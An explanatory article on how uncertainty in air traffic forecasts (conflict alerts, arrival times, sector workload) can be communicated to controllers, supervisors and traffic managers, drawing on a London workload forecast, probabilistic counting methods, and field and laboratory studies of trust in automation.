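# Communicating forecast uncertainty to air traffic controllers

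## Who uses air traffic forecasts and what uncertainty means in them

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. The people who do this work rely largely on forecasts of where two aircraft will be in ninety seconds, when a flight will reach the runway, how busy a piece of airspace will be in the afternoon, or whether storms will close a route in the evening. Computers have made such forecasts for decades, and machine-learning models now make some of them. Any of these forecasts can be wrong, and the size of the error varies with the weather, the traffic and how far ahead the forecast is. Communicating forecast uncertainty means telling users how large the error may be, in a form they can act on. Many tools instead give only a point forecast, which is a single value with no range or probability, or an alert that is either on or off.

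### Three users and their decisions

A licensed controller keeps aircraft separated, either around an airport or within a sector, a block of airspace handled by one controller or a small team. The controller does this by giving pilots instructions, such as to turn, climb or slow down. The shortest forecast controllers use comes from the short-term conflict alert, an algorithm that uses radar tracks to warn that two aircraft may soon come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership that develops air traffic technology, says these systems warn up to two minutes ahead, and expects the controller to assess the situation immediately and act. Other conflict tools compare planned flight paths up to about 20 minutes ahead, which gives the controller time to check the situation again before acting.

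The group supervisor decides how sectors are split and staffed during a shift. In quiet periods one controller can work two sectors as one. When traffic builds, the supervisor separates them again and has to find a second controller. The relevant forecast for these decisions is workload. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (Henderson, De Ath and Pepper, 2026) presents a workload forecast for up to 45 minutes ahead, while the standard industry tools forecast hours ahead. The nearest American equivalent of the group supervisor is the person in charge of the watch. Under *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* in the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, that person assigns controllers to positions, arranges their breaks and manages traffic volume. A controller takes on the role when no supervisor is available.

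Traffic managers regulate flows of traffic hours ahead rather than separating individual aircraft. In Europe they work at a "flow management position" in a control centre and coordinate with EUROCONTROL, which manages the European network. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) divides planning into a strategic phase seven days or more before the flights, a pre-tactical phase over the six days before, and a tactical phase on the day itself. When forecast demand exceeds capacity, the traffic manager can ask for a different arrangement of sectors, reroute flights, or impose a regulation, which assigns departure times to individual aircraft so that they do not all arrive at once. If the parties cannot agree on a regulation, the traffic manager makes the final decision. In the United States, according to the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, a national command centre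 decides when lost capacity requires a national measure, while local units can still adjust flows inside their own facilities, for instance by setting the distance between successive aircraft.

The roles overlap, and a European centre's supervisors may cover the flow position when traffic is light. But the consequences of a bad forecast differ considerably between roles. A false conflict alert takes a few seconds of a controller's attention, while a missed conflict may end with two aircraft too close together. If a workload forecast is too low, a supervisor may leave one controller with too much traffic. If it is too high, a traffic manager may delay dozens of flights unnecessarily. The traffic manager can usually revise the plan as the hour approaches, but a controller with two minutes' warning cannot wait for a better forecast.

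### Four things that people call "confidence"

Suppose a tool forecasts that a flight will arrive at 12:30, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. This figure is realistic, since Henderson and colleagues settled on 5 minutes for arrivals at waypoints (named points along a route) after comparing predicted and actual times. A developer asked to add "confidence" to this forecast could add any of four quantities.

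| Quantity | Example for the 12:30 arrival | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The tool's average error lies within 25 seconds of zero | How precisely somebody has measured the tool's average accuracy |
| Prediction interval | 12:22 to 12:38, with 90% probability | Where this flight's actual arrival will probably fall |
| Probability of an event | 16% chance of arrival after 12:35 | How likely one particular outcome is |
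| Internal score | 0.9 | Little, until somebody compares past scores with what happened |

People who ask for a forecast's "confidence intervals" usually want its prediction interval. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the 90% interval extends about 8 minutes either side. A designer could instead show a 50% interval, which extends about three and a half minutes either side, or a 95% interval, which extends almost ten. All of these describe the same forecast, so users can learn very little from an interval without its percentage.

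A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of an average. Say an engineer checks the tool against 400 past flights and finds an average error of zero. The uncertainty of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of flights, which is 5 minutes divided by 20, or a quarter of a minute. The 90% confidence interval is then about 25 seconds either side of zero. With 10,000 flights it would shrink to about 5 seconds, but the next flight would be just as likely to arrive eight minutes off. A user who took the 25 seconds for the uncertainty of the 12:30 arrival would underestimate it by a factor of twenty.

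Some evaluations of real tools report confidence intervals. Henderson and colleagues measured how closely their workload forecast rose and fell with the actual number of aircraft pairs needing attention, then did the same for a plain forecast of traffic volume. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in rank correlation was 0.064 to 0.211. This is good evidence that the new method did better on the day of the test, but a supervisor cannot use it to judge how far off the forecast for 12:30 may be.

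Mistaking a confidence interval for a prediction interval affects judgement. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed participants the results of a treatment with either 95% confidence intervals or 95% prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment. In a second experiment, displays of the uncertainty of an average led people to underestimate how much individual outcomes vary. Neither experiment involved air traffic control, but an operator who made the same mistake would also be too confident about a single case.

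The probability of an event comes from the same bell curve as the prediction interval. Since 12:35 is one standard deviation after the forecast time, the chance of a later arrival is about 16%. For many decisions this probability is more useful than the interval, because the decision depends on a threshold, such as the latest time a departure can fit in before the arrival. *Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) gives the example of a display of twenty dots that a passenger can count to find a 90% chance that the bus is at least eight minutes away. However, someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and the one on the screen may not be the one the controller needs at that moment.

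The internal score is the most misleading of the four. Many machine-learning classifiers give each possible answer a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A model that sorts flights into "late" and "on time" might give the 12:30 flight a score of 0.9 for "late". If only 60 of every 100 past flights with that score were late, the score may still rank flights sensibly, but a controller who reads it as a 90% chance will overestimate how likely the flight is to be late. Developers can correct this by converting scores to observed frequencies.

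### Checking stated uncertainty against outcomes

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a tool issues a thousand 90% intervals, about nine hundred of the arrivals should fall inside them. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 minutes but the tool assumes 5, its 90% intervals will contain only about 70% of arrivals. Some methods guarantee coverage in advance, under stated assumptions; otherwise, someone has to check the intervals against actual arrival times. Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful, since an interval extending an hour either side of the predicted time would contain almost every arrival but be too wide to help anyone.

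Forecast calibration is the corresponding check for probabilities. Of the flights that a tool gave a 16% chance of arriving more than five minutes late, about 16% should arrive that late. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a tool is useful either. If 16% of all flights run that late, a tool that gives every flight a 16% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which flights are more likely to be late.

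Average coverage can also hide whether a tool's intervals widen when its errors grow, which an operator needs to know. Suppose the arrival tool's errors have a standard deviation of 4 minutes on calm days and 10 minutes on stormy ones, one day in six is stormy, and the tool always shows the same eight minutes either side. Its intervals cover about 96% of arrivals on calm days and 59% on stormy ones, which averages to the stated 90% over the year. To cover 90% of arrivals in each type of weather, the interval would have to be about six and a half minutes either side on calm days and more than sixteen on stormy ones.

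### Appropriate trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust. For example, an operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both done damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers now call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. These definitions, used in *From Trust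 to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), fit a yes-or-no recommendation well, but they need some adjustment for a forecast such as 12:30, which will nearly always be off by some amount. Over-reliance on such a forecast means planning as though the error were smaller than it is, for instance by leaving a three-minute gap, and under-reliance means planning as though it were larger, such as by leaving twenty minutes on a calm day.

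More trust is therefore not an aim in itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), following older literature, defines trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A slick interface or a persuasive sales team can raise trust without improving the tool. Lee and See describe three ways trust can fail to match a tool. It may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its overall level is too high or too low. (Calibration here is a property of the person, unlike the forecast calibration described above.) It may lack specificity, as when a person trusts or distrusts a whole system without distinguishing its functions. Or it may have poor resolution, meaning that it hardly changes even though the tool's capability varies widely. For example, a controller may have the right level of trust in the arrival tool on average, but trust it the same moderate amount in sunshine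 and in thunderstorms.

A questionnaire asking controllers whether they trust a tool cannot show whether they use it well, and neither can a simple measure of how much they use it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one such measure, the "weight of advice". If a controller first expects a flight at 12:40, sees the tool's estimate of 12:30 and settles on 12:33, the controller has moved seven of the ten minutes toward the tool's estimate, a weight of 0.7. Whether 0.7 is too much depends on how good the tool was for that flight, so researchers have to vary the tool's reliability and see whether controllers' reliance changes with it.

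Few studies have objectively measured appropriate reliance among professionals. Of the 22 studies with such measures that Raees and Papangelis found, 20 used novices. By their count, seven studies reported that attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect. These results give reason to doubt that a display of uncertainty will work simply because it is informative.

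### The claim and its rival

One reason to show uncertainty is that, without an interval, controllers cannot see from the forecast itself when it is weak. The screen shows "12:30" on both the calm day and the stormy day. The controller can take that time at face value on both days, or add the same eight minutes on both, which is more than the calm day needs and about half of what the stormy day needs. Otherwise, the controller has to learn from experience where the tool is weak.

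Controllers may learn more from experience than this argument implies. A controller sees many flights in a week and finds out within the hour when each one arrived. Traffic managers get less feedback, because once they have delayed flights to prevent an overload, they never learn whether it would have happened. A software update can also change where the forecasts are weak without anyone in the control room noticing.

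Another argument for communicating uncertainty is transparency, regardless of any effect on decisions. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) treat describing a model's uncertainty as one way to make the model transparent, and Padilla and colleagues consider communicating uncertainty effectively to be necessary for scientific transparency. But Padilla and colleagues also warn that no display of uncertainty is guaranteed to improve judgement or trust, and that a careless one can make a difficult decision more confusing.

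The counterargument is that showing uncertainty on a busy screen takes up attention, and the distraction may outweigh the benefit. A controller with two minutes or less to separate two aircraft has little use for a probability distribution. Money may be better spent on improving the forecast itself. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports an improved conflict alert with a false alert rate 15% below that of the existing system, which helps controllers without giving them anything new to read. Extra marks on a display can also mislead. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people mistook the error bars on a temperature forecast for the day's high and low, even with the correct reading shown prominently beside the chart. Even scientists often misread intervals, according to a guide to such graphics in Scientific American.

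If the first claim is right, people who see the interval should rely on the forecast less when the interval widens and more when it narrows, and should make better decisions as a result. If the second claim is right and limited attention is the main constraint, uncertainty displays should work worst, among the three users, for controllers at short look-ahead times. They should work best for traffic managers, who have hours to decide and whose forecasts are usually less certain. Slower decisions or a heavier workload would also support the second claim. Whether controllers like the display is weaker evidence for either claim, though it may well determine whether anyone turns it on.

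## A London workload forecast that gives one number

The workload forecast that Henderson and colleagues published in May 2026 is meant to help group supervisors at the control centre in Swanwick, in southern England, decide when to split or combine sectors. It covers London Middle Sector, which lies between about 21,500 and 30,500 feet above several of Europe's busiest airports, so most of its aircraft are climbing or descending. The calculation allows for errors in every flight's arrival time but produces only a single number for each minute.

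### What supervisors have now

British supervisors already have a traffic forecast on screen, the Traffic Load Prediction Device. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, introduced it in 1993, according to ATC Network's *NATS selects Altran Praxis to support major air traffic control system*. It uses flight plans and radar messages to predict the load on each sector up to four hours ahead, early enough for supervisors to move staff. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes its display as a histogram of aircraft counts with a line for predicted complexity over it. The line shows a weighted sum of features, such as the number of aircraft climbing or descending, with fixed extra points for flights on routes that local experts regard as hotspots.

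The complexity line adds less to the histogram than one might expect. In London Middle Sector, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of aircraft but only 0.76 with the number of instructions controllers later issued.

Henderson and colleagues criticise this kind of model for calculating only one path for each aircraft, which means it cannot represent a climb that turns out slower than planned. They also criticise it for assuming that aircraft will follow their filed routes, although controllers often give them shortcuts or send them around storms. They add that it can overestimate the workload in a quiet sector because a few aircraft happen to be on hotspot routes. Users also get little help in judging the error. NATS's *Capacity and Demand Forecasting Service* (2020), a product sheet for a similar forecast, lists features including histograms of workload, occupancy and entries, but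 no range or probability.

### From arrival times to an expected count

The new forecast counts pairs of aircraft instead of single aircraft. A pair is "relevant" if the controller will have to separate the two aircraft or at least watch them closely. Henderson and colleagues found these pairs by adapting a rule-based filter that other researchers had tuned for a sector near Brussels. The adapted filter flags aircraft that will pass within 15 nautical miles of each other at overlapping altitudes in the next 12 minutes, with exceptions such as a slower aircraft following a faster one. Two licensed controllers corrected its mistakes over several rounds. On 50 new traffic snapshots, 84% of the aircraft it flagged were relevant in the controllers' view (precision), and it found 84% of those that were relevant (recall). The Brussels version had a precision of 67% and a recall of 72%.

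This filter works on a snapshot of traffic. To forecast the number of relevant pairs 45 minutes ahead, the method first has to estimate where each aircraft will be. A NATS data feed supplies predicted times at the waypoints on each route. Henderson and colleagues divide the routes into legs of 5 to 10 nautical miles, interpolate the times at the ends of each leg, and treat each time as the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The probability that an aircraft is on a given leg then takes one subtraction:

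P(between A and B at time t) = P(passed A by t) − P(passed B by t)

Suppose an aircraft is due at waypoint A at 12:25, at B at 12:30 and at C at 12:35, and the supervisor wants a forecast for 12:30. The aircraft is due at A one standard deviation (five minutes) before then, so the probability that it will have passed A by 12:30 is 0.84. The probability is 0.50 for B and 0.16 for C.

| Position at 12:30 | Calculation | Probability |
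|---|---|---|
| Not yet at A | 1 − 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Between A and B | 0.84 − 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Between B and C | 0.50 − 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Past C | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The subtraction is valid because an aircraft that has passed B must already have passed A. If the errors at A and B were independent, the probability of being between them would be 0.84 × 0.50, or 0.42, and an aircraft would have an 8% chance of having passed B but not A. In *Strategic Planning in Air Traffic Control as a Multi-objective Stochastic Optimization Problem*, Marceau, Savéant and Schoenauer (2013) rule out this impossible case by making each waypoint time depend on the one before it.

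The legs in the example are longer than the real ones. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in a minute. With a standard deviation of 5 minutes, even its most likely one-minute leg has a probability of only about 8%, so the forecast spreads each aircraft's probability over a long stretch of its route.

Henderson and colleagues then estimated how often aircraft on two particular legs interact by running their filter on snapshots taken every two minutes throughout 2024. For every two legs, they divided the number of snapshots in which the filter found a relevant pair of aircraft by the number in which aircraft occupied both legs. If aircraft were on both legs in 200 snapshots and formed a relevant pair in 60 of them, the rate would be 0.3. They calculated separate rates for each month because traffic changes with the season. Two legs that aircraft had never occupied at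 the same time got a rate of zero, so an unusual combination of routes adds nothing to the forecast even if it would be hard work for the controller.

Finally, the method multiplies the three numbers for each combination of legs and adds the results to get the expected number of relevant pairs at that minute. For example, if two aircraft each have a probability of 0.34 of being on their respective legs and the rate is 0.3, that combination contributes 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.035 of a pair. Adding gives the right expected count even when the pairs are related, but multiplying the two occupancy probabilities is correct only if the two flights' timing errors are independent.

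### A better ranking on one day

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on one day in May 2025, issuing a forecast every minute from 06:00 to 16:00. They compared each forecast with the number of relevant pairs the filter found when the forecast time arrived. The rank correlation was 0.68 at 45 minutes ahead, against 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft in the sector. At 30 minutes ahead, the figures were 0.68 and 0.54.

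They rebuilt the day 10,000 times from randomly chosen 15-minute blocks to check whether the difference might be luck. They used blocks because traffic barely changes from one minute to the next, and treating each minute as independent evidence would have exaggerated how much data they had. The average difference at 45 minutes was 0.134, with the 95% confidence interval given earlier, 0.064 to 0.211, so luck is an unlikely explanation for that day's difference. But ten hours contain only 40 such blocks, and data from one day can't show how the method performs in winter or during a major disruption.

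That interval covers only the method's average advantage, so a supervisor looking at a forecast of five pairs for 12:30 still has no prediction interval, such as "two to nine pairs, with 90% probability". The correlation of 0.68 doesn't provide one either. It is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of errors, so a forecast that was exactly half the true count all day would still score 1.

The "actual" counts used to judge the forecast came from the filter, whose results differ from controllers' judgments for some aircraft. Nobody asked the controllers on duty how busy they had been. Henderson and colleagues say the tool still needs trials on live data and careful consultation with supervisors.

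The published plot for the day shows the forecast as one line and the filter's count as another. The peaks mostly coincide, including the busiest hour, from 12:00 to 13:00. But the forecast line has no uncertainty band, so a supervisor watching it in real time could not tell from it which peaks were reliable and which depended on a few doubtful arrival times.

### Three ways to expect five pairs

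In an invented example, a supervisor wants a second controller in place whenever the number of relevant pairs reaches eight, and the forecast for 12:30 is five. At least three different situations could produce that forecast, and a single line doesn't show which one applies.

| Situation | Chance of eight or more | What the supervisor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Five pairs are certain to occur | 0% | Leave the sector combined |
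| Ten independent pairs each have a 50% chance | About 5% | Leave it combined and look again in 15 minutes |
| Ten pairs all depend on one delayed flow of traffic, which is equally likely to arrive or not | 50% | Find a second controller now, and ask about the flow |

With ten independent pairs, the total will be between three and seven about 89% of the time. With the delayed flow, the controller will have ten pairs to deal with if the flow arrives and none if it doesn't. Five is the correct expected count for the delayed flow, but it can't be the actual count.

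The right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an overload is ten times as bad as bringing in a second controller, the supervisor should bring one in when the chance of an overload is above 10%. That means bringing one in for the delayed flow but not in the other two cases. A supervisor who sees only "5" has to treat all three alike, and will either leave one controller to handle the delayed flow alone or regularly call in colleagues who aren't needed.

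A prediction interval would separate these cases, but it wouldn't describe the delayed flow well. "Zero to ten pairs" is accurate, but many readers would assume the answer is probably near the middle. A short note that ten pairs depend on the delayed flow would be more useful, because the supervisor could phone to ask when those flights will leave.

Real forecasts also hide such differences. Wanke, Callaham and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Airspace Demand Predictions for Traffic Flow Management Applications*, collected over 400 million forecasts of peak aircraft counts in American sectors and measured the errors in those for light traffic. They left out busier periods because traffic managers would have stepped in and changed the outcome. In sectors with mixed traffic and a limit of eight aircraft, the same forecast peak of six meant a 12% chance of exceeding the limit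 if the forecast was made 15 minutes ahead, 28% if it was made an hour ahead, and 41% if it was made two hours ahead. Much of the increase came from flights that the software could not count because their operators had not yet filed a plan.

### What an interval would need

The London method produces an average, but an interval requires the whole distribution of possible counts. In *Probabilistic Traffic Models for Occupancy Counting*, Boucquey, Hately and colleagues (2017) show how to calculate this distribution for a plain count of aircraft. They calculate the probability that each flight has entered the sector but not yet left, using the same kind of subtraction as in the London forecast, and then add the flights one at a time. At each step, the probability of a given count is the sum of the probabilities of two cases. Either the flights already added make up that count and the new flight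 is absent, or they make up one fewer and the new flight is present.

If three flights have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of being in the sector, the first two give a 5% chance of no aircraft, 50% of one and 45% of two. Adding the third makes the chance of two aircraft 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2, or 46%, and the chance of all three 0.45 × 0.2, or 9%. A supervisor could read the chance of any overload directly from this distribution, and software could draw a 90% band from it, as Boucquey and colleagues did.

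They tested their forecasts on one day in May 2017, in a sector run by EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht. An hour ahead, the existing single-number forecast was wrong by 2.39 aircraft on average. Their forecast, a distribution, scored 1.07 on a measure that equals the average error when a forecast is a single number. If errors follow a normal distribution, stating the right spread around an unchanged forecast lowers this score by about 30%. The score fell by 55%, so the historical data they used probably improved the central estimate too.

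Henderson and colleagues could not simply apply this procedure to pairs, because one aircraft can belong to several pairs. Suppose an aircraft has a 50% chance of being in the sector, and would interact with four others that are certain to be there. The number of pairs will be zero or four, whereas four independent pairs would usually give one, two or three. A simulation could avoid this problem by drawing a timing error for every flight, placing each aircraft on the corresponding leg, using the historical rates to decide which pairs interact, and counting them. After 10,000 repetitions, the range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the counts would be a 90% prediction interval.

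That interval would still be too narrow if the program drew every flight's error independently. A headwind, a line of storms or a closed runway delays many flights together, so early and late flights cancel out less than they would if their errors were independent. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every two items that vary together, and assuming independence sets those terms to zero. For ten independent pairs with a 50% chance each, the variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 1.6. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the variance rises to 7 and the standard deviation to 2.6. A 90% interval that ignored the correlation would extend 2.6 pairs either side of the forecast instead of about 4.4, and would contain the outcome only about 67% of the time. Some links between flights lower the variance, as when controllers hold one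 aircraft back because another has taken its place in a sequence, but shared delays are likely to matter more at 45 minutes.

Valenzuela, Franco and Rivas (2017), in *Sector demand analysis under meteorological uncertainty*, offer a way to include shared delays. They took 51 versions of a weather forecast, each with slightly different starting conditions, and calculated the paths of 464 flights toward a sector in north-west Spain under each one. All the flights in one version meet the same winds, so their errors are correlated. The probability of exceeding the sector's capacity is the share of versions in which the flight count exceeds it. This method covers only errors caused by weather, so the London program would have to pick one version of the weather for all flights and then add delays specific to each airport and each flight.

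The fixed standard deviation of 5 minutes may also be too small for flights that have not yet departed. Marceau and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the figure at 4 minutes for airborne flights and 15 minutes for those still on the ground. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 15 minutes would reduce the probability that the aircraft is between A and C from 68% to 26%. London Middle Sector lies directly above busy airports, so much of the traffic in a 45-minute forecast has probably not taken off when the forecast is made. Gilbo and Smith (2010), in *Probabilistic Predictions of Traffic Demand for En Route Sectors*, examined about 39,000 American flights and also found much larger errors for those waiting to depart. These flights were more likely to be late than early, which a symmetrical bell curve cannot represent. Henderson and colleagues recommend testing other distributions,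 and standard deviations that grow with distance.

Gilbo and Smith drew their forecasts as an expected count with a bar extending one standard deviation on either side. The bar is a prediction interval, although they call it a confidence interval, and it covers only about 68% of outcomes if the errors are roughly normal.

A developer could also train a model to predict the ends of an interval directly. Henderson and colleagues trained their 2025 model, which predicts how many instructions controllers will issue in the next ten minutes, to estimate the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. The two outer estimates form an 80% prediction interval, but the researchers included them only to make training more stable and used just the median afterwards. They intended the model for research rather than for the control room. Still, it suggests that technical difficulty is not the only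 reason workload forecasts lack intervals. Another way to produce an interval is conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from a model's past errors.

Any of these intervals would need to be tested on many days of traffic, including days with storms and airport delays. The supervisor's limit may need to change as well. Boucquey and colleagues describe a theory that sector capacities already include a margin for errors in the count, which would explain how supervisors can manage with a single number. If the limit of eight pairs includes such a margin, a supervisor who compares it with the top of a prediction interval allows for the same uncertainty twice and will split the sector more often than necessary.

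## How controllers judge tools that do not state their uncertainty

Controllers have worked for years with tools that predict conflicts and flight paths without giving an interval or a probability, and they do not believe everything on the screen. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that current systems flag possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do about them. Controllers can therefore discount doubtful warnings if they have some way to identify them. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland have watched how controllers do this at work.

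### Trust with contours

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions with 12 controllers, which lasted about an hour on average. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents that could give instructions to aircraft.

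They describe trust in a tool as having "contours". A controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others, and learns to tell those situations apart. One controller thought that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but took extra care in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before." Another said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding them out.

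Both judgements could be true of one tool. Suppose a tool checks 500 pairs of aircraft and warns about 100 of them. Fifty of the warnings are right, and the 400 pairs without a warning all pass safely. The tool is right about 450 of the 500 pairs, or 90%, although its precision is only 50%. Procter and Rouncefield do not name the tools, so the controllers may have had different ones in mind. Nobody checked either figure against a log of warnings and outcomes. The interviews are good evidence that controllers vary their trust with the situation, but we can't tell from them whether controllers vary it by the right amount.

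Controllers learn some of what they know about a tool from colleagues. British controllers work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern, and members of a watch swap tips about what the tools do well. Different watches use the same tools in different ways, so two watches may allow for different errors in the same forecast. A stated uncertainty interval would at least give both watches the same initial estimate of the error.

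*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) lists four resources that controllers use to judge a tool. They use their own or their colleagues' experience to recognise unusual cases that need checking. They also use their understanding of how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. Finally, they are trained never to rely on tools alone.

Knowing how a tool works can greatly help controllers judge its output. The conflict detection that Procter and Rouncefield describe uses the clearances (instructions to aircraft) that controllers have issued, so a controller who sees an odd warning can check whether somebody entered a clearance wrongly. A machine-learning forecast with hundreds of inputs offers fewer such clues. Comparing tools can also mislead controllers, because two tools that use the same wrong wind forecast may agree.

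### What controllers in Zurich and Geneva did about uncertainty

Allowing for a tool's errors is only part of how controllers handle uncertainty. *Uncertainty management in enroute air traffic control* (Corver and Grote, 2016) reports 80 hours of observation in the Zurich control centre and 50 in Geneva, covering more than 86 controllers. Corver, who made the observations, worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. The uncertainty came from many sources, including wind, engine settings, thunderstorms, missing flight plans and conflicting information about military airspace. Controllers responded in three ways.

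| Strategy | Examples from the two centres |
|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty | Phoning a neighbouring sector for better information; projecting two aircraft forward to estimate how close they will pass |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | Leaving extra space between aircraft in strong winds; preparing a backup plan; keeping an aircraft on frequency until a neighbouring centre's intentions are clear |
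| Increasing uncertainty | Letting a pilot choose when to descend; handing an aircraft to the next sector early; letting a pilot fly a heading around a storm |

An interval would be most useful when controllers acknowledge uncertainty, because it could show how much extra space to leave. It would be less useful when they increase uncertainty on purpose. For example, a controller may let a pilot choose when to descend, so that the pilot can avoid turbulence, as long as the aircraft reaches its new level by a given waypoint. The controller has already set limits on the descent, so an interval around its predicted start would add little.

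Zurich's controllers had only planning and measuring tools, while Geneva's also had conflict-detection software. One of Geneva's tools listed aircraft that it predicted would pass within 10 or 15 nautical miles of each other, although the required separation was 5. The wide threshold partly serves as an uncertainty interval because it allows for errors of several miles, but it also makes the list longer by including many pairs that would have passed safely.

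Geneva's conflict tools did not account for the uncertainty that wind causes. Corver and Grote say this was deliberate, because more sophisticated models of aircraft performance were not yet reliable. The tools projected aircraft forward much as a controller would, and controllers then allowed for the wind from experience. In Corver and Grote's view, this simplicity helps controllers see what a tool can and can't do, and keeps them practised at detecting conflicts themselves. It also leaves the allowance for wind to each controller's judgement, which the study did not measure. But adding an interval to such a tool could make matters worse if the calculation ignored wind, because the interval would be too narrow on windy days and a controller who trusted it would leave too little space between aircraft.

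Corver and Grote also say that controllers want an automatic alert when the data behind it are reliable, missing the problem would be dangerous, and watching for it unaided is demanding. A route deviation meets these conditions if the radar data are good. They recommend tuning the timing and sensitivity of alerts to avoid nuisance warnings. They also note that controllers sometimes miss a change of colour and that animation can distract them.

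Corver and Grote also report that controllers did not prefer to see uncertainty as degrees of probability, because it would clutter the display. The evidence for this is weak. Neither centre used such a display, apart from a weather radar overlay that controllers could switch on when needed, so the study could not compare work with and without one. Later in the article, Corver and Grote offer clutter only as a possible explanation for the absence of probabilities. They also observed no emergencies, which are typically the most uncertain situations.

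### How far experience can replace an interval

Together, the field studies suggest that controllers build their own model of a tool's errors. This should work well when the same errors recur often, the controller soon sees the outcome, and the tool stays the same. A conflict tool in a busy sector may meet all three conditions. Laboratory studies, mostly with students or people recruited online, give some idea of what happens when a tool does not meet these conditions.

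Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it, and gave a lot of weight to the latest outcome. The model that fitted best overall uses a simple rule:

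new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model runs the rule at a slow rate and a fast rate, and switches from the slow one to the fast one when their estimates differ enough. Typical rates were about 0.03 and 0.35. When a tool becomes less reliable, a person's estimate at the slow rate closes half the gap to the tool's new reliability after about 23 cases, on average. At the fast rate, a single failure lowers an estimate of 90% to below 60%. A controller who sees dozens of warnings in a shift will get through 23 cases quickly, but 23 cases of an event that happens once a week take more than five months.

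Even a perfect learner would struggle to judge how well a tool forecasts rare events, because there are few cases to learn from. A tool that fails one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, so a controller who has seen 20 correct forecasts cannot safely assume that the tool fails much less often than that.

People may give too much weight to their early experience with a new tool. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people an aid for judging whether an image contained more blue or more orange. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, yet their stated trust did not follow the changes in reliability. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it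 more throughout.

People's stated trust may also differ from their behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment without feedback, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, recorded how often participants changed their answers to match the aid. Stated trust stayed flat, but the two groups' behaviour changed in opposite directions, in line with the aid's reliability. The effect was small, and neither group's trend was statistically clear on its own. The result is still a reason for caution with interviews, since controllers may adapt to a tool better or worse than they say.

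Reported beliefs were similarly stable in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). After seeing whether an AI had been right, participants left their stated belief about its accuracy unchanged in 67.3% of 7,200 trials. Some may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

A software update can make a controller's experience with a tool misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI called Marvin to label objects as defective or not. Some updates made Marvin more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases it had previously got right, and the teams then did worse. An update to a conflict tool could cause the same problem. If it fixed the tool's predictions of one aircraft catching up another but made its predictions of climbs worse, controllers would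 keep double-checking the catch-ups and trusting the climbs.

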